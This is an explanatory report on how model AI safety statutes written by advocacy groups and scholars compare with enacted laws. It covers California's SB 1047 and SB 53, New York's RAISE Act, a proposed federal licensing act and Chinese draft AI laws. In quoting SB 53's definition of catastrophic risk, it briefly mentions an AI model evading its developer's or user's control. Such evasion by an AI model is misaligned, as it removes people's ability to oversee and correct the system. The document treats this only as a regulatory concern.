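# Model AI statutes written by scholars and think tanks, and what reaches enacted law

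## What a model statute is and how a draft becomes law

A model statute is a complete draft law that someone outside a legislature writes and offers to legislators, who may adopt all of it, part of it or none. Advocacy groups, think tanks, companies and university scholars have written such drafts for artificial intelligence (AI). The outcomes vary widely, as two American cases show.

On 9 April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy organisation in Washington, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The Center's *Release* (2024) describes a full federal statute with a new regulatory agency, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers. On the page that presented the text, *Model Legislation* (2024), the Center invited congressional offices to use any portion they liked. Politico Pro reported that the draft had no congressional sponsor,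 in a passage reproduced in a LessWrong post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A year later Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, published an account of the Center's results. He listed 406 congressional meetings and three offices that had accepted edits to their own bills, but no introduction of the act itself.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), now in force, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report any "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In a floor analysis, staff of the California Legislature (2025) listed three outside groups as the bill's "source": Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. That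 listing applies to the whole bill, so it does not show who drafted the incident clause or any other.

### Model acts, policy papers, bills and codes

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of volunteer attorneys founded in 1892, drafts two kinds of laws for the states. A uniform act is meant to be the same in every state, so the Commission urges states to pass it exactly as written. A model act can serve its purpose even if a state adopts only part of it. According to Capitol Weekly's *Using model or uniform acts for bill drafting*, legislatures usually treat a model act as a starting point. Drafters have to check its definitions against existing state law, find out how courts elsewhere have interpreted it, and rewrite it in the state's drafting style, so some wording changes even when nobody objects to it.

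A policy paper recommends rules without writing them. It may say that companies should report serious incidents, but a statute has to define an incident, name the office that receives the report, set a deadline and attach a penalty. Many proposals never get that far. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal issued a one-page AI framework in September 2023 and, by Green-Lowe's account, never published a bill based on it. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King published a two-page framework in April 2024 and had a bill by December, though it dealt only with misuse related to weapons of mass destruction.

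A draft becomes a bill when a legislator introduces it, and from then on the legislature controls the text. A voluntary code binds only those who sign it. Twenty AI companies signed one, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in May 2024.

### Frontier models, training computation and severe harms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its day. SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

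Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It takes a vast number of additions and multiplications, and lawmakers use the total as a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. One such operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Statutes count the total used in training, not the number per second. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach 10^26, the threshold that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set in October 2023 and that most state bills still use. The European Union's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. A developer knows the total before release, so it is convenient for a law that applies before any harm occurs. However, critics of an earlier California bill argued that more efficient training could produce dangerous models below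 any fixed threshold, as *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) recounts.

The harms at issue are extreme. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes biased hiring software and faked videos, which take up far more of state legislators' time. European rules also cover threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

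### Where the wording can change

An outside author controls a text only until a legislator introduces it, and the introduced bill may contain little of what finally passes. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 dates from 7 January 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed that year protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster, but did not yet require companies to publish anything about safety.

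Committees consider the bill next, and California's SB 53 changed substantially at this stage. On 9 July 2025 Wiener announced amendments that added disclosure duties. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, welcomed them as drawing on the advice of a state expert group. The Senate had already approved the bill 37 to 0, so its unanimous vote was for a text without the provisions SB 53 is now known for. Further amendments in early September were meant to address opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen changes, including the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

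To pass a bill, both chambers of a two-chamber legislature must approve the same text, so a chamber that voted on an earlier version has to vote again. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7 on 12 September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's more demanding bill on the same subject.

A bill's text can change even after the governor signs it. In New York, the governor can negotiate changes as a condition of approval, as Governor Kathy Hochul did with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025. According to *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Hochul signed the act on 19 December on condition of an amendment, which legislators introduced in January 2026 and she signed in March. The amended act closely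 follows California's. The June version covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, while the amended act uses California's test of 10^26 operations, with a further threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

Agencies must then implement the statute. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel for incident reports and may designate federal rules that meet set conditions. From 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats three major questions as still open at this stage: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their published safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Governors can also add pressure. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*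 (Moses 2026) describes an executive order of 18 September 2026 in which Newsom told agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and "kill switches", both of which SB 53 had left out.

### Three routes into the statute book

Outside groups can work directly with a legislator. California records this openly, so the names of SB 53's sponsor organisations are public. In Congress, by contrast, Green-Lowe declined to name the offices that took his edits because doing so would breach Washington norms. Legislators also get drafts from associations they belong to. MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* describes how some of these associations produce model policies for members to introduce in their own states. People who want less regulation use this method too. One such association, the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC),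 adopted four model AI bills over about two years while calling many pending state regulations "problematic".

Scholars can draft a law before the government does, which is an established practice in China. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023, a few months after the State Council announced plans for legislation. Graham Webster writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, that such texts sometimes feed directly into an official draft. They can also become outdated before a law is passed. Scholars wrote a draft personal-information law at a government office's request in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

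Parliaments and regulators can also commission drafts from experts. Brazil's Senate appointed a commission of jurists to prepare its AI bill. In the European Union, legislators wrote broad duties into the AI Act and left the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which expert-led working groups drafted. Commissioned experts have a recipient who asked for the text, which the Center for AI Policy never had, but the recipient is not obliged to keep what they write.

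A law may have more than one origin. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened an expert working group, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented its findings that June. The legislature's analysts described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that report, and they also listed three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors. Some of the same people have worked on AI policy in several jurisdictions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Rishi Bommasani helped write the California report and was vice chair of a working group for the European code. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired another of the code's groups. Shared authors and advisers may explain a resemblance between two texts as well as borrowing does.

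Legislators also copy from other states' bills. Dougherty (2026) reported in Capitol News Illinois that the Illinois law of July 2026 was based on the California and New York bills. The Illinois law goes further than those bills, however. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The act takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

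The main drafts and laws in China, the United States and the European Union are these:

| First date | Draft or law | Author or lead legislator | Jurisdiction | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published August 2023 | Model AI law, version 1.0 | Zhou Hui's team, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | China | Expert draft without legal force | DigiChina |
| Introduced February 2024 | SB 1047 | Scott Wiener | California | Vetoed September 2024 | Phillips-Robins and Singer |
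| Published April 2024 | Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act | Center for AI Policy | United States (federal) | No sponsor at publication; rewritten April 2025 | Green-Lowe |
| Enacted June 2024 | AI Act, later with a voluntary Code of Practice | EU legislators; expert working groups for the code | European Union | Enacted | CSIS |
| Introduced January 2025 | SB 53 | Scott Wiener, with three sponsor organisations | California | Signed September 2025; in force | AGORA |
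| Passed June 2025 | RAISE Act | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes | New York | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026 | IAPP |
| Introduced June 2025 | House Bill 4668 | Sarah Lightner | Michigan | At an early stage in June 2026 | CSIS |
| Sent to governor June 2026 | SB 315 | Illinois General Assembly | Illinois | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

### A small share of AI bills

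Frontier AI safety laws attract attention out of proportion to their number. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislatures, tracked 1,102 AI-related state bills in 2025. Only a dozen, about one per cent, were frontier safety bills, and they were spread over nine states. The same count included 33 broad consumer-protection bills and 320 on deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). PYMNTS reported that an official of the National Conference of State Legislatures gave a similar total for the year, roughly 1,000 bills, of which about 100 were enacted. Governors had signed two frontier safety bills, SB 53 and RAISE, by the end of December. That is two in twelve, compared with about one in ten for AI bills overall, though a dozen bills are too few for a reliable comparison.

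It is harder to say how much of this legislation derives from model statutes. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest attempt to measure this. It compared the text of 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with two model bills, one associated with the software company Workday and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Each year a handful of bills resembled the Lawyers' Committee text, and the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 was very close to it. The number of bills resembling Workday's fell markedly in 2025. Neither model bill is a frontier safety draft, and the study used only the most recent version of each bill, so it would miss any borrowed clause that a committee had already removed.

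## Publishing a complete act or sponsoring a live bill in the United States

An American group that wants an AI safety law can write a complete statute and then look for a legislator to introduce it, as the Center for AI Policy did in Congress between 2023 and 2025. It can also find a legislator first and help with a bill that is already moving, as Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action did in the California legislature. A group that writes a complete act can include everything the problem seems to require, but perhaps nobody will introduce it. A live bill has a real chance of passing, but its sponsors have to accept what the legislator, the committees and the governor do to the text.

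### A federal licensing act

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to license frontier AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI policy, went through the text section by section in *RTFB* (2024) and explained how the licensing system would have worked.

The act sorted AI systems by level of concern. Developers had no duties for systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. For systems above that threshold, they had to register their training plans in advance and test the systems every month. If a system scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks (standard tests of ability), the developer had to stop training and report it. The system then counted as "high-concern" and needed a permit, as did any other system that had a dangerous capability or was close to the frontier.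 The act also created a category for extremely high-concern systems but gave the agency 12 months to define it and 30 months to say when, if ever, a developer could release such a system.

The act created four permits, covering hardware, training, possession of the model's weights, and deployment. Each was specific enough that a developer had to apply again if it added an undeclared feature or substantially changed its user base. Narrow tools such as weather forecasters and fraud detectors qualified for a form of less than two pages. Randomly chosen panels of three officials, called "AI judges", had 60 days to decide each application. They scored it on matters such as cybersecurity, the developer's reputation, and the developer's ability to predict what its model would be able to do. A developer that lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

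The agency would also have tracked high-performance AI chips. Developers would have faced strict liability, so victims would not have had to prove fault. Anyone who knowingly trained a system after a refusal would have risked 10 to 25 years in prison. The president could have declared an AI emergency for up to a year, during which the government could have suspended permits, seized model weights or halted all frontier work.

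### What readers made of the text

Mowshowitz called the draft serious and thoughtful and supported most of this design, but he objected to some of its terms. He thought 10^24 operations was too low a starting point and the liability rules were about as severe as they could reasonably be. The scoring worried him more, because a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what score would get it a permit, and officials who could weigh an applicant's reputation could also shut out newcomers or people they disliked. He also noticed that the penalties gave a developer that expected to be refused a reason not to apply, since using or improving a frontier model without ever seeking a permit was a misdemeanour, while training one after a refusal was a felony.

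Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had more difficulty meeting the draft's deployment criteria. These included plans to monitor a system, shut it down if necessary and control later changes to it, none of which a developer can do after publishing the weights. The draft also required officials to consider the benefits of openness, but Mowshowitz concluded that they could not honestly pass such a model once it counted as high-concern. He thought this was the right result and expected supporters of open models to oppose it however it was worded.

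Libertarian critics rejected the act. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, meaning government control of expression before it happens. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. His most telling example concerned the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress strike down an agency's rule and bars the agency from reissuing one that is "substantially the same". Under the draft, a rule was different enough if one threshold or consequence had changed by 20%, so the agency could have adjusted a rejected number by a fifth and reissued the rule. Mowshowitz was impatient with Chilson's rhetoric but agreed that this provision should go.

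Chilson expanded his case in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an essay for the libertarian magazine Reason. Green-Lowe (2024) answered three of his points in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. Green-Lowe wrote that the act exempted weather models, but Mowshowitz describes a short application form for them, which is lighter treatment but not clearly an exemption. Chilson had also objected that open-source projects would have to track their users. Green-Lowe replied that they would pay no application fees and that regulators had to treat them fairly, which does not answer the objection, since the criteria for holding model weights included knowing customers' real identities. His reply about the emergency powers was stronger. He said they would lapse after two months without the president's approval, not six as Chilson had written.

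One commenter made the opposite complaint, that the Center had fixed technical numbers in the statute that an agency should set. The reply was that the act let the agency's head update the thresholds by regulation, which is the kind of discretion that alarmed Chilson. An author who publishes a complete text has to defend all of it at once, and the answer to one critic can strengthen another's objection. Even so, the draft drew a kind of criticism that a one-page framework could not have, and the faulty 20% rule came to light because the Center had written it down.

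### The rewrite and the closure

In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a new version, the Responsible AI Act, which exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors, instead of panels of officials, would decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. A new federal office would review the auditors' work and could demand more before issuing a deployment permit. Green-Lowe said he wanted a text that Republicans could accept more easily, with more private auditing and less bureaucracy, but the act kept the permit requirement, so the government could still stop a release. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that the act was ambitious compared with anything Congress was discussing, but described it as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity.

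The Center had already begun to offer smaller proposals. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), published in July, just over three months after the first act, asked only for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. The plan for 2025 contained three "bite-sized" policies for offices that found the full act too much. The Center also told offices they didn't have to credit it for anything they borrowed.

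The Center held its 406 congressional meetings and 20 events in under two years with an average staff of about six. Three offices accepted its edits, some of which widened a safety office's powers or protected its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, but a critic pointed out that many bills had passed inside larger packages, so the slow session cannot be the whole explanation. Because the Center never named the offices, outsiders cannot compare the bills before and after the edits. The meetings and edits are evidence that staff took the Center seriously, but not that any member of Congress wanted a licensing law.

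The Center closed in 2025 because it ran short of money. In May it had about $150,000 in the bank and costs of $133,000 a month, after eight funders and donors had turned it down. A former staff member blamed hasty hiring, gaps in technical expertise and disagreements over direction, as well as funders who set too high a bar for political work. The rewritten act was only weeks old when the money ran short, so the closure is weak evidence of whether that text could have found a sponsor. The first act is better evidence, because it had been public for a year without a sponsor.

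### The dispute over research and advocacy

In a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe generalized from the Center's failure to raise money. He estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He wrote that most of the research was too abstract to help in a political fight, and that the field had a long list of "orphaned" policies that nobody had turned into a proposal or championed. His former colleague put the ratio nearer five to one and estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding. Both men had worked for an advocacy group that had just run out of money, and the ratio depends on which jobs count as advocacy.

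There is a reasonable case on the other side. Clumsy advocacy can make an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, while a weak research project usually wastes only its own budget. A donor also has reason to hesitate to fund a group that several better-informed funders have turned down. The Center's defenders answered that AI was entering party politics anyway. They also doubted that meeting with one safety group makes a staff member less likely to meet with another, since a staff member who becomes interested may take more meetings.

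California's record doesn't fit either side's account very well. Research did shape a law there, but the governor had requested that research because advocates had already put a bill on his desk.

### SB 1047 and the report that followed

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (unrelated to the Center for AI Policy), Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. The bill was nearly as ambitious as the Center for AI Policy's federal act, published two months later. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, required safety protocols before training began, and made developers hire outside auditors. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model. The main difference from the federal act was that SB 1047 did not require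 permits. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but developers would have judged that risk themselves, knowing that the attorney general could sue.

Both chambers passed SB 1047 with liability, audits and a shutdown requirement still in it, so working through a live bill didn't force the sponsors to start small.

Each of the strongest provisions had opponents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts fears that the liability clause would expose companies to large legal risks, that the shutdown duty would hurt open-source development and that cloud providers would end up spying on their customers. LawAI, a legal research institute, defended the design on the grounds that companies rather than regulators would choose which precautions to take, that private parties could not sue and that the bill capped penalties at levels unlikely to ruin a large developer.

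In his veto message, Newsom gave different reasons. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on a large model even in its most basic uses, and he asked for rules grounded in evidence about how AI was developing. The complaint about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law also applies only to the largest models and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it differs from the vetoed bill in what it requires of them. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes the veto to industry pressure. That would fit the pattern, but it is a reporter's interpretation that the veto message does not confirm.

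After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford (who had opposed the bill), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They circulated a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for comment. LawAI was among the respondents and agreed that some policies should address foundation models as a separate category. The final version appeared on 17 June 2025.

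The report based its argument for disclosure partly on the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. AI companies likewise know more about their models' risks than anyone else, so the report recommended making that information available to policymakers and outside experts. It proposed requiring developers to report harmful incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It suggested protecting whistleblowers who report serious risks, even if no one has broken a law. It also favoured independent evaluation, and thresholds that officials could revise or replace as the technology changed. It said lawmakers should concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what search engines and other existing tools allow.

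Transformer noted that these recommendations mostly resembled policies Newsom had just vetoed. They now came from experts he had chosen, one of whom had publicly opposed the earlier bill. The report's support made a proposal easier to make, but the report did not seriously discuss legal liability, and SB 53 has no clause making developers liable for catastrophic harm.

### SB 53 between July and September

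The timing suggests that the report changed the bill. Within about three weeks of its publication, Wiener added the disclosure duties that SB 53 had lacked, along with incident reporting. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, writes that Wiener revised the bill to align with the report's recommendations.

In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed further amendments, several drawn directly from the report. They would require developers to publish the capability levels at which they would act, to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and to warn the authorities of an imminent threat within 24 hours. Developers would also need an annual outside audit from 2030, a delay meant to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0. The report had brought audits back into consideration less than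 ten months after the governor vetoed a bill that contained them.

The audits stayed in the bill for about seven weeks, until the amendments of 5 September removed them, even though, as the committee noted in its September analysis, they matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. The same amendments removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers and auditors.

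Opponents also cited the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted its warning against thresholds based on a company's characteristics, since a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model. They correctly argued that the bill's revenue test, by then $500 million, ignored this advice. The legislature departed from the report on both audits and company size.

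The companies' positions had shifted since 2024. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in support of the bill, contrasting its disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. No other major developer supported it openly. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it. In August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill has a narrower provision that lets the state accept federal rules in place of its own only if they are at least as strict. Several people who had opposed SB 1047 praised its successor, including the venture capitalist Martin Casado and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI.

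Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The earlier bill had failed, but their coalition got a second chance within a year, with the same legislator. The September 2025 list of SB 53's supporters also included the Center for AI Policy.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislators passed their bill before California's did, and without an expert report of their own. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates the bill to March 2025, and BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, records its passage on 12 June, five days before the California report came out. The bill was stricter than the final version of SB 53. It gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. It also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk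 of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done.

Governor Hochul did not act on the bill until December. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, so Hochul could point to a milder law in California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. The amendment she made a condition of signing became law in March 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*.

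California's example probably made it easier for Hochul to ask for those changes, since the amended act closely follows SB 53. Federal pressure may also have influenced her. CSIS notes that President Trump issued an executive order on a national AI policy framework the month she signed, as part of a wider campaign against regulation his administration considered burdensome. The sequence of events isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations, but it shows how much a governor can still change after both chambers have voted, when the bill's supporters have no committee hearing left in which to object.

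### Drafts that would limit regulation

Groups that want fewer AI rules also write complete statutes. ALEC, the association of conservative legislators, has a model Right to Compute Act, under which a state could restrict the private use of computing power only if it met a demanding legal test. In April 2025, Montana enacted a law with the same name and principle. The similarity doesn't establish that Montana copied the model, because ALEC can turn a law that one state has passed into a model for the others. Montana's law also adds some regulation, since it requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure.

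A more detailed example is Ball's (2025) draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would require any company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years to publish a safety framework. If minors might use its products, a company with 25 million monthly users would also have to publish a "model specification", which sets out how its AI is supposed to behave. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from imposing new obligations on how developers train, evaluate or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and mandatory disclosure.

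The last of these areas includes disclosure of safety assessments, which is much of what SB 53 requires. Yet Ball's definition of catastrophic risk is almost word for word the one in the July version of SB 53, including the figures of 100 people and $1 billion "in damage to rights in money or property". Most of the critical safety incidents he lists match that version too. Ball's draft would make disclosure a federal duty and stop states from adding to it, so he disagrees with California more about who should make the rules than about whether large developers should publish their safety plans.

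### Choosing between the two

The best argument for a complete act is that it would be ready the next time prominent people warn Congress about AI. Leading researchers and executives did so in the spring of 2023, but by Green-Lowe's account the safety movement had neither a bill to offer nor people in Washington to promote one. A complete act also lets readers see how its parts depend on one another, which a state bill that has lost half its clauses cannot do. For example, a government that might one day need to halt a training run must already know who owns the chips and employ people who understand them.

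But a group that drafts a model bill has to still exist when legislators are ready to consider it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Congress was considering many frontier AI measures of its own and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. By then the Center had been closed for about a year. Its texts were still public, but its staff could no longer explain them to interested congressional offices or point out what the companies' versions omitted.

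Slow progress in Congress is normal, so a year without a sponsor is weak evidence against a complete act. Repeated interest that never extends to the core of the text is stronger evidence. Offices asked the Center to comment on their own bills, and some accepted its edits, but none is known to have introduced even one section of its act. The Center's retreat to smaller proposals within months of publication is further evidence against the complete act. A rewrite can help if it answers an objection that particular legislators have raised. The Center wrote the 2025 version to be more acceptable to Republicans in general, and it named no Republican who had promised to introduce it.

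The argument for sponsoring a live bill is simpler, since California now has a law, SB 53, that binds companies that previously made only voluntary promises, or made few. Anthropic acknowledged that SB 53 would formalise what it and several competitors already did, but argued that without a law companies might cut back on safety disclosures to keep up with their rivals. Tran gives the example of xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, which had drawn criticism for publishing little about its safety testing.

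On this route, a bill can lose its means of enforcement as it advances, and its sponsors may not notice how much has gone because every step looks like progress. One warning sign is a concession that wins nobody over. In their letter on the 5 September text, the trade groups thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further, and they repeated their earlier request for a period of at least 60 days in which companies could correct violations without penalty. Another warning sign is the loss of several checks that were meant to support one another. Once amendments had removed the audits, Transformer observed, detecting a broken safety promise would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up, and the same amendments had narrowed the group the law would protect for doing so.

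The sponsors had little time to object, since the Assembly passed the bill a week after those amendments. They continued to sponsor it. Withdrawing their support would have risked losing the disclosure duties along with the audits and giving Newsom a reason for another veto.

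## Scholars' drafts of a Chinese AI law

The Chinese government has not published a draft AI law, so outside groups there have no official text to amend, unlike SB 53's sponsors in California. Instead, three teams of legal scholars have written complete draft statutes since 2023. They disagree most sharply about whether a company should need government permission before it builds or releases a powerful system.

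### Why scholars write first

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues an annual plan listing the laws it intends to prepare. Years can pass before the National People's Congress, the legislature, releases an official draft for comment, and scholars publish their own proposals in the meantime. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, released the Model Law in August 2023. The team's leader, Zhou Hui, is deputy director of the academy's research office for internet and information law. Webster reports in the DigiChina forum that the team's explanatory note presented the text as a reference for legislators and said a version 2.0 would follow.

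Scholars' drafts are not legally binding and fall outside the four tiers of Chinese rules that Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. Those tiers are laws passed by the legislature, administrative regulations of the State Council, rules made by ministries and localities, and lower normative documents.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that experts have substantially shaped Chinese legislation, citing the 2021 personal-information law as their example. Their source is an interview with the scholar Zhou Hanhua, which Webster also uses for his account of the 2005 draft that became outdated. Experts may have influenced the law through advice without their wording surviving, so the example is poor evidence that legislators copy scholars' clauses. Several of the article's five authors are also among the 30 named creators of the Model Law's version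 3.0, so they have a stake in whether experts shape legislation.

### The three teams

The CASS team released version 1.0 on 15 August 2023, version 1.1 three weeks later, and version 2.0 on 16 April 2024. Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025 at a legal forum in China, according to 杨's Legal Daily article *让知产力绽放新质生产力*.

A rival text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 16 March 2024. It is usually called the Scholars' Draft and has 96 articles. Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, worked on it with five academics from other universities and an engineer from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

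Much later, on 24 September 2026, the law school of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and three associated institutes released version 1.0 of their draft, with 99 articles. The team had begun with 174 and cut them in five rounds of revision over nearly six months. It visited more than 20 companies and consulted ministries. Sun Xiaoxia, who directs the university's Digital Rule of Law Institute, explained the design in an interview with Red Star News (红星新闻), *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). Version 2.0 followed on 7 November, with detailed rules for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user.

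### How the negative list would work

The CASS Model Law centres on a negative list, which names the activities that need a permit and leaves the rest free or subject only to registration. Its first version is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

A new National AI Office would write the list and update it periodically (Article 23). It would consider how important a type of AI was to the economy and society, and the harm to national security, the public interest, individual rights or economic order if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained the system. The Office would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect.

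A company would need a permit before developing or providing anything on the list (Article 24). The applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also need specialists in safety and human supervision, an ethics review system, technical safeguards, emergency procedures and enough money. Its application would have to include a safety assessment.

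The Office would check the paperwork within 10 working days and decide within 45 days of accepting the application, a deadline it could extend by 10 days. It would have to give reasons for refusing a permit. Each permit would have a stated duration and scope, and the holder would have to apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changed the risk (Article 29). The Center for AI Policy's American act contained a similar rule. The Office could suspend a permit after a major safety incident or repeated smaller ones, and revoke it if the company failed to correct the problem.

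Providers of everything else would register only after launch. Within 10 working days of offering a service, they would file their contact details, the service's area of application, its algorithm types and their own safety assessment (Article 44). The authority would issue a registration number within 30 working days if the file was complete. The article on processing gives officials no ground to reject a complete file because the product looks dangerous. All providers would have to test for security before launch and audit their compliance at least every two years.

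The draft did not name any items for the list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which arranged the translation, observed in the DigiChina forum that the balance between safety and innovation would depend on what regulators put on it. The criteria offer limited guidance. Read literally, they concern the damage that would follow if an outsider attacked or stole a system, which fits a power-grid controller better than a model that causes harm while working as designed. Article 61 of the Scholars' Draft uses almost the same list of interests but grades AI by how much harm it may cause.

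Version 1.0 also had a cross-reference error. In the translation, the penalty for operating without a permit applies to violations of Article 32, which lets members of the public ask the Office for clarification, but the prohibition is in Article 24.

Later versions kept the negative list but made the terms around it easier for companies. According to Wang and colleagues, version 2.0 added an expert ethics committee, specific duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for spending on AI safety. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, kept licensing and registration under the negative list. It added support for small companies, incentives for open-source work, and a safe harbour that limits liability for generative AI. Version 3.0 also protects whistleblowers, which version 1.0 did not mention, and requires officials to check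 whether laws still suit the technology.

### Designation instead of a permit

The Scholars' Draft has no negative list. A developer needs a licence only where another law or administrative regulation already requires one (Article 49), as for medical services and self-driving vehicles. All developers and providers must assess security risks before offering a product, but they may do this themselves and need not wait for approval.

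Stricter duties apply to "critical AI" (Article 50). The category covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The draft gives no numbers for that level. Officials decide which systems qualify and notify the provider, which then has seven working days to register. The provider must also run a dedicated safety department, name a responsible person, assess the system at least once a year and report to the authorities. Officials may test the system at random and commission an outside audit.

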